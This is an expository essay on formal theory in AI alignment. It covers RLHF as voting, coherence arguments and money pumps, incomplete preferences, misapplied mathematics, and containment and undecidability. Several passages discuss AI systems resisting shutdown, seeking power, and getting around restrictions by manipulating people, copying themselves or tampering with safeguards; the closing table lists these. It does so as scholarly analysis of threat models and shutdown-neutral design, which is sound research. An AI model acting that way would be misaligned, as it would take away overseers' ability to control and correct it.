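The traders can reduce this cost by trading less often. If they trade only when v exceeds c by at least g, inducing honesty costs (1 − g)³/3 and trade creates a gain of 1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3. The cost exceeds the gain until g reaches 1/4, where both equal 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no feasible mechanism yields a higher expected gain.

A simple game achieves this. The seller and buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have suited them both.

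*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with setting a price of 1/2 in advance and letting each side accept or refuse.

| Arrangement | When they trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures known | v is greater than c | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Best feasible mechanism | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 (0.141) |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 (0.125) |

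The fixed price achieves three quarters of the full gain, and neither trader has to guess anything about the other.

Anyone who has haggled knows that bluffing can spoil a good deal, but the theorem shows that no change in the rules can fully prevent this. By the calculation, the unavoidable loss in this case is about 16%. The theorem also improves on the Coase theorem by identifying an obstacle to efficient deals, which is that each side knows something the other doesn't. Clearer property rights would not remove this obstacle for the factory and its neighbor.

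As with Arrow's theorem, the conditions are a list of what we could give up. A government could subsidize the trade. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that induce honest reporting and need no subsidy, but some people expect to lose from them and would have to be forced to take part.

The theorem also assumes that every value within the two ranges is possible. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. If the other values in the ranges have even a tiny probability, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies and perfect efficiency is impossible. But the fixed price still works nearly all the time, so the loss may be tiny too. We can't judge from the theorem alone whether the problem is serious, so the calculation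 with particular figures is worth doing.

### Training a language model as a vote

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual Bradley–Terry method assumes that people prefer y to z with probability

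1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))),

and chooses the scores that make the observed answers most likely. If people disagree only because they make mistakes, this is an ordinary statistical estimate. If they disagree because they want different things, fitting a single set of scores amounts to holding an election.

Some work on this subject restates older theorems. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback and concludes that no voting rule lets developers train a model on such feedback while respecting democratic norms, which it describes as treating everyone who gives feedback equally. The proof is Arrow's, with responses as the options and annotators as the voters, and nothing in it depends on language models. The conclusion is too strong, because the Borda count treats all voters equally. Arrow's theorem rules out only the combination of five conditions,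 and someone who applies it to training has to explain why training should meet them all, including independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions, which is more useful to someone choosing a rule.

Another result uses old mathematics but tells developers something they probably didn't know. If the Bradley–Terry method can assign any score to each response, it ranks the responses by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted chance of beating a randomly chosen response equals the share of such comparisons it wins. That share is its Borda score, and the predicted chance rises with its reward, r(y),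 so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, and several people rediscovered it before anyone applied it to language models.

Developers who use this method have therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it, along with its faults. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators who understand the rule could label strategically, as Borda's voters could. Adding a near-duplicate response can also change the winner. Suppose three annotators prefer response A to response B and two prefer B, so A wins. Now add B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, B′, and two rank them B, B′, A. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, B gets 12 and A gets 11, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

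This violates independence, which is easier to defend here than in elections because the number of paraphrases of B depends largely on how someone happened to sample responses from a model, whereas Nader's presence on the ballot was a fact about the election. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others. Developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

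Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of responses before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related finding that feedback training respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison.

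Scores cannot represent Condorcet's cycle, because they always put the responses in order. The method called Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and trains the model to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any other model. If the town's three buildings were responses, the trained model would produce each a third of the time. This is also an old idea from voting theory.

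### When rewards have to generalize

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) needed new mathematics in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* because a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, whereas voters in an election rank every candidate. The model calculates each score from the response's features, which limits the scores it can give. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features. If there is only one feature, and three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on it, a weighted sum can put them in only two of the six possible orders.

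Ge and colleagues assumed that each annotator also judges by a weighted sum, with their own weights. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method, and any other method that minimizes a loss of the usual convex kind, can then violate unanimity. The learned reward may rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

Four responses are enough for this to happen. Suppose two annotators judge each response by adding its scores for detail and clarity, and a third wants as little detail as possible. All three compare every pair.

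| Response | Detail | Clarity | Value to the first two | Value to the third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the learned reward puts C slightly ahead. The annotators disagree about every other pair, and the responses in those pairs differ more, so those pairs largely determine the fitted weights, which are about 0.35 for detail and 0.18 for clarity. At these weights, D loses more for its lack of detail than it gains for its clarity. C and D are so similar that ranking them correctly would barely improve the fit. If the method could score each response separately, it would put D above C, as the Borda count does.

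Ge and colleagues' proof contains a small error. They say that weights of 1 and 1 produce the majority's ranking in their example, but those weights reverse the crucial pair. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that other weights repair the proof, so the theorem still holds.

A second theorem concerns rules that use only the majority's choice for each pair. One such rule, the Copeland rule, always respects unanimity in ordinary elections. But Ge and colleagues proved that when the output has to come from a weighted sum, every such rule sometimes violates unanimity. Sometimes no weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. It treats a pair the same way whether 51% or 100% of the annotators agreed on it, and in some cases they will all have agreed on the pair it reverses.

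Unlike Arrow's conditions, these are compatible, so the fault lies in the standard methods. Ge and colleagues found a rule that respects unanimity and also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can. The rule fills the ranking one place at a time, choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that the weights and the unanimous preferences allow.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its parameters. They also proved that the learned reward respects unanimity if the reward is a weighted sum, the compared responses differ equally often in every direction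 and by the same amount, and some further assumptions hold. Even then, the learned reward can violate majority preferences. The result on unanimity suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare, without replacing the training method.

None of these theorems establishes how often a real reward model ranks a pair of responses against a unanimous preference. In the four-response example, the wrongly ranked pair is almost a tie, so the mistake would hardly matter. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

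Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's score depart from the linear reward's weighted sum and looked for the smallest total departure that would satisfy the conditions. Developers can't use these departures for unseen responses, so a second method looks for weights that, without any departures, violate fewer of the annotators' shared preferences. On a dataset of human judgments, this method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16% compared with the Bradley–Terry method.

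## Equivalence theorems and coherence arguments

The standard theory of rational choice gives every possible outcome a number, called a utility, much as a reward model gives every response a number. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences obey four conditions choose exactly as if they assigned utilities to outcomes and maximized the average utility. Their result is an equivalence theorem, a proof that two descriptions apply to the same cases. Alignment theorists later cited it to argue that any sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it were maximizing something.

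### Four axioms and a number

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with probabilities. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
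- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get Z in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

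Suppose Dana prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying home. We can set u(beach) = 1 and u(home) = 0. If a lottery between the beach and home gives a high enough chance of the beach, Dana prefers it to the city break, and if the chance is low enough, she prefers the city break. At some chance in between, say 70%, she is indifferent, so u(city) = 0.7.

This lets us work out other choices. Suppose Dana can have either a 60% chance of the city break or a 50% chance of the beach, and stays home otherwise. The city break is as good to her as a 70% chance of the beach, and independence lets us substitute one for the other. The 60% chance of the city break is therefore as good as a 42% chance of the beach, so she should prefer the 50% chance. Comparing expected utilities, 0.42 and 0.5, gives the same answer. The city break's utility of 0.7 only summarizes what Dana would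 choose, and she may never have thought of that number.

### What a forecaster gains from axioms

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for*, accept that axioms are useful for advising people how to decide, but ask how an equivalence theorem could help an economist who only wants to predict what people will do. If 78% of the people in a study choose as utility maximizers would, then the same 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms, so no data could favor one description over the other.

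Their answer is that axioms persuade, because people may recognize that an axiom is reasonable when they can't tell whether an equivalent formula is. This matters most when data can't settle the question because a theory is undeveloped, has already failed some tests, or can't be tested where economists want to use it.

In 1948, expected utility was undeveloped, and leading economists, including Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz, saw no reason to give it special status among theories of risk. By 1951 they had changed their minds, largely because of letters and conversations in which Leonard Savage defended the axioms. Savage derived independence from the "sure-thing principle", which implies, for example, that someone who would take the train whether or not it rains should take it without checking the forecast. Economists had hardly begun to apply the theory, so they could not yet compare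 its successes with its failures.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate how an axiom can help with a failed theory by imagining an economist who cites the first welfare theorem to defend markets. A skeptic objects that most people don't maximize functions. The economist replies that the assumption isn't so demanding, since it amounts to saying that people's choices are transitive. People sometimes violate transitivity too, and the psychologist Amos Tversky liked to claim that he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom. But economists still have to choose among imperfect theories, and the axiom helps them judge how bad this one is. However, the economist's reply may persuade too easily, because it doesn't mention completeness, which utility maximization also requires.

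Prospect theory is the best example of an axiom improving a prediction. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles, including their tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. Their version covered only gambles with at most two outcomes besides no change. An obvious way to extend it was

V = f(p₁)v(x₁) + … + f(pₙ)v(xₙ),

where v(x) is the value of gaining x and f(p) is the weight someone gives to a probability of p. Suppose a person treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%, and let v(x) = x for simplicity. A lottery pays $90, $91 and so on up to $99, each with a 10% chance. The prizes add up to 945, so the formula values the lottery at 0.2 × 945 = 189. It values a certain $100 at only 100. The formula therefore predicts that this person would rather have the lottery, although every prize in it is less than $100.

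This violates the axiom of first-order stochastic dominance, which forbids choosing a lottery if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that the formula allows such violations unless f is linear, in which case the formula reduces to expected utility. John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed an alternative that ranks the prizes from best to worst and applies f to the chance of winning at least a given amount. The weight on $98, for example, is f(0.2) − f(0.1). The weights sum to 1, so the lottery's value is an average of its prizes and can't exceed 99. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this approach in 1992.

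Experiments might not have settled the matter, because gambles with many outcomes confuse people, and their choices might have refuted both formulas. The axiom gave economists a reason to choose one anyway. Rejecting the first formula took only one axiom and a counterexample, but Gilboa and colleagues say the full set of axioms in the 1992 paper also played a key role in the theory's success.

### Money pumps

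Alignment theorists wanted to predict the behavior of machines that nobody could yet test, so they had reason to rely on axioms. They argued that agents who violate the axioms lose things they value. Thornley summarizes the argument roughly as follows. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't do this, so they will act as if they maximize expected utility. People who accept this "coherence argument" often add that such systems will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

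The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a red mug to a blue one, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay $1 to swap any mug for one it prefers. It starts with the red mug and $10.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red mug and $1 | Green mug | $9 |
| 2 | Green mug and $1 | Blue mug | $8 |
| 3 | Blue mug and $1 | Red mug | $7 |

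The agent preferred each trade to refusing it, but it now has the mug it started with and $3 less.

Even this example depends on an unstated assumption that the agent doesn't look ahead. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the offers stop once it refuses one, it can foresee that taking the blue mug will lead it to buy the red one, which it likes less than green. It therefore stops after the first trade and keeps the green mug. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Philosophers have designed more complicated pumps that work on agents who look ahead.

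### Every behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the coherence argument's conclusion is empty even if the argument works. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history of what happens. Let U be 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximizes U, whatever it does.

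For example, if the owner of the mugs gets a utility of 1 from each of the three trades, then losing $3 on a round trip maximizes the owner's utility. A rock likewise maximizes the utility of lying still. Both are utility maximizers only in a trivial sense, which gives no reason to expect them to seek power.

To give the conclusion content, we have to restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose only the final mug and the final amount of money count, and more money is always better. Then no utility function can explain the three trades, because the owner could have kept the red mug and $10 but ended up with the red mug and $7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't include this restriction, so someone who applies the theorem to AI has to argue for the restriction separately.

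Economists face the same problem. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, note that we could trivially explain why someone buys insurance by saying that they like buying it. Saying that they dislike risk is more useful, because this also predicts how they will invest.

Ronny Fernandez, defending the coherence argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but proposes calling a system goal-directed if describing it by a utility function lets us predict its behavior more briefly. The short description "it tries to win" lets us predict a lot about a strong chess program, whereas Shah's U is just a list of everything the agent does. This is a sensible way to avoid calling a rock goal-directed. But a system can maximize some utility function without having a short one, so we would still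 need a reason to expect advanced AI systems to have short ones.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that the coherence arguments may discourage behavior even if they permit it. If the owner of the mugs cares about money and notices the missing $3, it has a reason to change its behavior, even if that behavior maximizes some utility function. This seems right, but it applies only to agents that already care about outcomes. Shah doesn't deny that AI systems may care about outcomes, and writes in a comment on Thornley's post that there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed, but that they aren't based on coherence.

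### The egg and the album

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Suppose somebody is offered either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two piles of $10 would make them prefer that pile. But many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a "preferential gap", which completeness rules out. People do have to choose, but they may choose arbitrarily, which doesn't show that they are indifferent.

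Suppose Erin prefers the egg with $100 to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg with $100 and the egg alone, so Erin would have to be indifferent about the $100.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferences like these. Erin starts with the egg and $100. She can swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might make both and lose $100.

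| What Erin does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuses the first trade | Egg and $100 |
| Accepts the first trade, refuses the second | Album |
| Accepts both | Egg |

Unlike the owner of the mugs, Erin never prefers to trade, so she can refuse at either step. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and $100, this rule forbids her to take the egg alone, so she keeps the album. Her preferences are still incomplete, but she can't lose the $100.

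The rule could force Erin to choose something she likes less than another option on offer only if every option at the second step were worse than one she had turned down at the first. If she can foresee the offers and her strict preferences are transitive, she would have avoided this by taking the better option at the start.

Sami Petersen extended this result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers whole plans, rules out those its current preferences make unacceptable, and avoids any that were previously worse than another remaining plan. Petersen proved that agents that follow this rule and reason backward from the end never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

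The philosopher Adam Bales questioned whether advanced AI systems would need to avoid every such loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports his argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and has limited benefits. The owner of the mugs, for example, loses nothing unless somebody offers the right trades in the right order. The owner might do better to put its effort into learning what mugs are worth.

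### Do gaps survive?

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, defends completeness by arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences could do better, as judged by those same preferences, if it committed itself to more complete ones. Wentworth had earlier argued that such an agent could refuse to trade in either direction, and that there was nothing wrong with this.

Suppose Erin will receive either the egg or the album, with equal probability. Whichever she gets, someone will offer her the other plus $100 in exchange.

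| Erin receives | If she refuses to swap | If she has committed to swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg | Album and $100 |
| Album | Album | Egg and $100 |

Once Erin has the egg, she has no preference between keeping it and swapping it for the album plus $100. But before she knows whether she will receive the egg or the album, committing to swap is better, because she has an even chance of ending up with either one whether or not she swaps, and swapping also gets her $100. Someone who makes this commitment trades just as if she were indifferent between the egg and the album.

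Petersen's rule gives Erin the same benefit without new preferences. She compares whole plans before she knows what she will receive, so she never adopts the plan of refusing both swaps. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that the rule still completes her preferences in effect, just at the first step. Petersen replied with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water and arbitrarily sets off toward one of them. Once the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option all along.

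Petersen's answer refutes the claim that agents without complete preferences must pursue dominated strategies. The critic still has a point about prediction, because a planner's later choices may look the same whether it had a preferential gap between options or was indifferent between them. Petersen also considered agents that meet options they hadn't foreseen, and proved that in some such cases there is a permanent limit on how complete their preferences can become in practice.

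Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design a system that doesn't resist being shut down. If a system has such a gap between being shut down sooner and later, it prefers neither, and making one option slightly better needn't give it a reason to interfere with the off switch. This doesn't show that developers can train a system to have such gaps, and complete preferences may be simpler to build.

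### The missing axiom

Completeness is the first axiom on the list, but the coherence argument left it out. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which tried to derive expected utility from avoiding "vulnerabilities". Omohundro treated the absence of cycles as if it guaranteed a complete ranking, but Erin's preferences contain no cycles and still don't rank the egg against the album.

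The other theorems people cited don't fill the gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is about how to act on observations, does involve them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson gives a money pump for completeness, but it is the one Erin escapes, and his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

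When Thornley claimed that no coherence theorems exist, Shah offered one in the comments. Let A(w, w′) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world w to world w′. If no round trip costs the agent money overall, then whenever it would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, it would have to be paid to move from w₃ back to w₁. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles and doesn't establish that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah himself pointed out that the notation already assumes completeness, because A gives an amount for every pair of worlds. Arrow and Debreu's notation similarly had no way to represent externalities such as smoke.

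Decision theorists had doubted completeness for decades. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Savage worried about how to tell indifference from incompleteness, and that Aumann argued in 1962 that rationality doesn't require completeness. The same assumption appears in the data developers use to train language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators generally have to pick one response and can't say that the two are incomparable.

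Shah thought the formal details added little, because he had already argued in plain English that coherence arguments don't show an agent must have preferences at all. This is fair as a criticism of the original argument. But identifying completeness as the axiom at issue made the objection more useful, because Thornley and Petersen then knew which condition to drop and which ones they could keep. They could ask what an agent without complete preferences would do, and prove that it need not lose anything.

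## When mathematics adds little

Some formal work adds little except an appearance of rigor. The symbols may stand for things nobody can measure, the theorem may be an old one with its terms renamed, or the paper may present a result about a model as a result about the world.

### Symbols for things nobody can measure

If you squeeze a plastic ruler from both ends, it bows to one side. If you then push the middle toward the other side, it moves only a little at first and then snaps across. The mathematician René Thom developed a general theory of such jumps, which Christopher Zeeman named catastrophe theory. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how the theory became a fad in the 1970s and then an embarrassment.

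Let x be the position of the ruler's middle, a how hard you squeeze, and b how hard you push. In a simplified version, the ruler rests wherever its energy

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

is at a local minimum. If a is 3, the resting positions satisfy x³ − 3x = b. As b rises from zero, a ruler that is bowed to the left stays on the left until b reaches 2. That resting position then disappears, and x jumps from −1 to 2. To make the ruler snap back, you have to push the other way until b is −2. Thom's main theorem is that if such a system has at most four control variables like a and b, its typical jumps come in only seven types.

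Zeeman applied the theory to stock-market crashes and to the 1972 unrest at Gartree Prison in England. In the prison model, a and b stood for the prisoners' "alienation" and "tension". Zeeman measured tension by adding together sickness, applications to the governor, and welfare visits, but there is no obvious reason to weight these equally. Suppose one week has 10 cases of sickness and 4 applications and visits, and the next has 5 and 10. With equal weights, the second week is tenser, by 15 to 14, but if sickness counts double, the first week is tenser, by 24 to 20.

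Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* in 1977 that many models based on catastrophe theory were too vague to be useful, and that others used spurious numbers or broke the theory's own assumptions. For example, the theory requires something for the system to minimize. For a bent ruler this is energy, but nobody had identified an equivalent for a prison. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they examined a model of war and concluded that its catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". If we choose a model because it has sudden jumps, we can't use it to explain why wars start suddenly.

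The prison model also implies that, as with the ruler, tension would have to fall well below the level that started a riot before calm returned. But to test this, we would need a measure of tension that nobody had chosen to fit the model.

Defenders replied in 1980 that the critics were rejecting what was valuable in the theory along with its faults. Rosser accepts most of the criticism of the prison study but thinks some of the other objections are too broad. For example, Sussmann and Zahler argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, which would count equally against every nonlinear statistical model. Rosser also cites a 1986 study of Great Lakes trout, which used a simple catastrophe model to look for ways of catching many fish without making the population collapse. That model had a better chance of being useful because people can estimate the number of trout. Thom eventually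 agreed that the main criticism, the models' "pragmatic inadequacy", was "in essence well founded", though he still valued the theory as a way of classifying similar situations.

### Huntington's equations

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington summarized his theory of why modernizing countries become unstable in three equations:

- social mobilization / economic development = social frustration
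- social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation / political institutionalization = political instability

Koblitz (1984), in *Matematika jako propaganda*, the Czech version of a 1981 essay, asks what units these quantities have and whether the usual rules of algebra apply to them. If they do, social mobilization equals economic development times mobility opportunities times political institutionalization times political instability, which Koblitz considers absurd. When a student he knew made similar criticisms in a seminar, the professors and other students objected, and some had trouble following the algebra.

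The mathematician Serge Lang used the equations in a campaign to keep Huntington out of the US National Academy of Sciences, which rejected him in 1986 and again in 1987 (*NAS Rejects Huntington for Second Straight*, The Harvard Crimson). Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, defended Huntington. In *Unclad emperors* (1988), Simon argued that people often reason about magnitudes using only their order, without units. On this reading, the first equation means only that frustration rises with mobilization and falls with development.

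Simon's reading answers Koblitz's objection because it doesn't allow anyone to multiply the quantities. It also lets us chain the three claims together and conclude that instability rises with mobilization and falls with development, as long as everything else stays the same.

But in modernizing countries, mobilization and development usually rise together. Suppose mobilization goes from 2 to 4 and development from 2 to 3. Frustration, which is mobilization divided by development, then rises from 1 to 1.33. If only the order of the values matters, we could also measure development by the square of the original number, which goes from 4 to 9. Frustration then falls from 0.5 to 0.44. The equations therefore don't predict whether frustration rises or falls in the case Huntington most wanted to explain. The claims that remain are easy to state in words. In an abstract reproduced in *Economists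 As Bullying Witch Doctors* (2008), the historian Esther-Mirjam Sent reports that the mathematicians asked Simon, "Why not use plain English that everyone can understand?"

Data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Koblitz recalled in *Mathematics and Narratives* (2014) that Huntington had also favorably cited a statistical study that classed South Africa, then under apartheid, as a "satisfied society". Few people would say that the study's index, though measurable, measured satisfaction.

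### The halting problem under another name

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; final version 2021) applies this result to AI. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that strict containment is impossible.

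Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program P, we could write a second program that simulates P and, if P stops, does something harmful. The second program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do.

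McDermott's renaming test shows that this argument contains nothing specific to harm or superintelligence, because the proof still works if we replace "harms people" with "prints the number 7". An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but we don't conclude from Turing's theorem that laptops are uncontrollable.

The theorem also doesn't prevent us from verifying a particular program. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and do something harmful if it found one. Nobody could be sure that this program was safe until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and there is still no method that works for every program. Engineers have also proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification.

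The standard axioms of mathematics aren't enough to prove how some programs will behave. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. If there isn't one, we can't use the axioms to prove that the search will never succeed. But developers can build programs that are easier to verify. Undecidability rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so developers can also use a cautious checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe. This checker blocks some harmless programs but never lets a harmful one through.

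*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine's traits, such as being contained, are decidable. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems, but propose building systems from components that developers have proved to be aligned and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

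This second proposal avoids the theorem but leaves most of the practical difficulty. Building from proven components works only for properties that still hold when the components are combined. In the earlier example of the secret key, the radio signal and the electricity use each revealed nothing, but together they revealed the key. Guaranteeing that a system stops doesn't make it easy to check either. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must either stop or repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps. We could in principle find out which by waiting, but the number of steps doubles with each added bit, just as the rows of a truth table double with each added variable. Someone also has to define "harm" before anyone can check for it.

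The theorem does rule out a universal scanner for dangerous AI, which could be useful to know for someone planning to develop one. It is also more relevant to agents that write and run their own code, because their behavior depends on programs the developers haven't seen. But developers can still restrict which programs an agent may run.

### Chameleon models

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists argued over whether regulators should make banks borrow less. *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, argues that banks should fund themselves heavily with debt. In its model, people will pay extra for safe, liquid claims such as deposits, and banks can supply these without any risk of failing. The model also leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. The conclusion is unsurprising under these assumptions, since the main danger of borrowing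 is absent.

In *Chameleons: The Misuse of Theoretical Models in Finance and Economics* (2014), the finance professor Paul Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a doubtful connection to reality but people still apply its conclusions to the real economy. When somebody questions the assumptions, defenders answer that it is only a model. Selten avoided this by stating his caution about the chain store at the outset.

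Pfleiderer also points out that a theorist can usually find assumptions that lead to a desired conclusion, so a model that reaches the conclusion is weak evidence for it. He recommends first checking the assumptions against what we already know about the world and discarding models that clearly fail. Some economists, following Milton Friedman, reply that unrealistic assumptions don't matter if a model predicts well. That defense applies only when somebody has tested the predictions, which nobody can yet do for many claims about future AI.

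The economist Paul Romer made a related complaint in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015) about "mathiness", his word for writing that mixes words and symbols but leaves the links between them loose. He contrasted this with the work of Robert Solow, who connected the word "capital" to a variable in an equation, to figures in national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone could see. A later growth model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added an input called "location". Romer objected that location had no unit of measurement and that nobody could observe it, yet McGrattan and Prescott assumed without explanation that a country's supply of it was proportional to its population.

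The term "location" is unclear in the same way as Huntington's "frustration". DeAngelo and Stulz, by contrast, use terms with clear meanings and state their assumptions plainly. If Pfleiderer is right, though, they claim more in their title than they prove. Conant and Ashby similarly drew a conclusion about the brain that went beyond their theorem.

### Dangers that a simple model cannot include

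Pfleiderer's advice leaves us in a difficult position if every model we can analyze fails the check. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest that this may happen with the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a model would have to include to help us evaluate a common argument for the claim, and take no position on the claim itself.

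Kovarik and colleagues begin with a rocket pointing at the Moon. Bob says that it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model for judging Bob's argument can be wrong about many things, but it has to include the Moon's motion. The researchers apply the same reasoning to each step of the argument about AI.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
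|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Concepts like "harm" are not basic parts of the model | An agent with two actions, labeled "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to dismantle things for resources | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual meeting place whose parts are inert |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
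| A powerful agent can get around restrictions | At least one way to do so, such as manipulating people, copying itself or tampering with the restrictions | A copy of the Earth in the game Minecraft |

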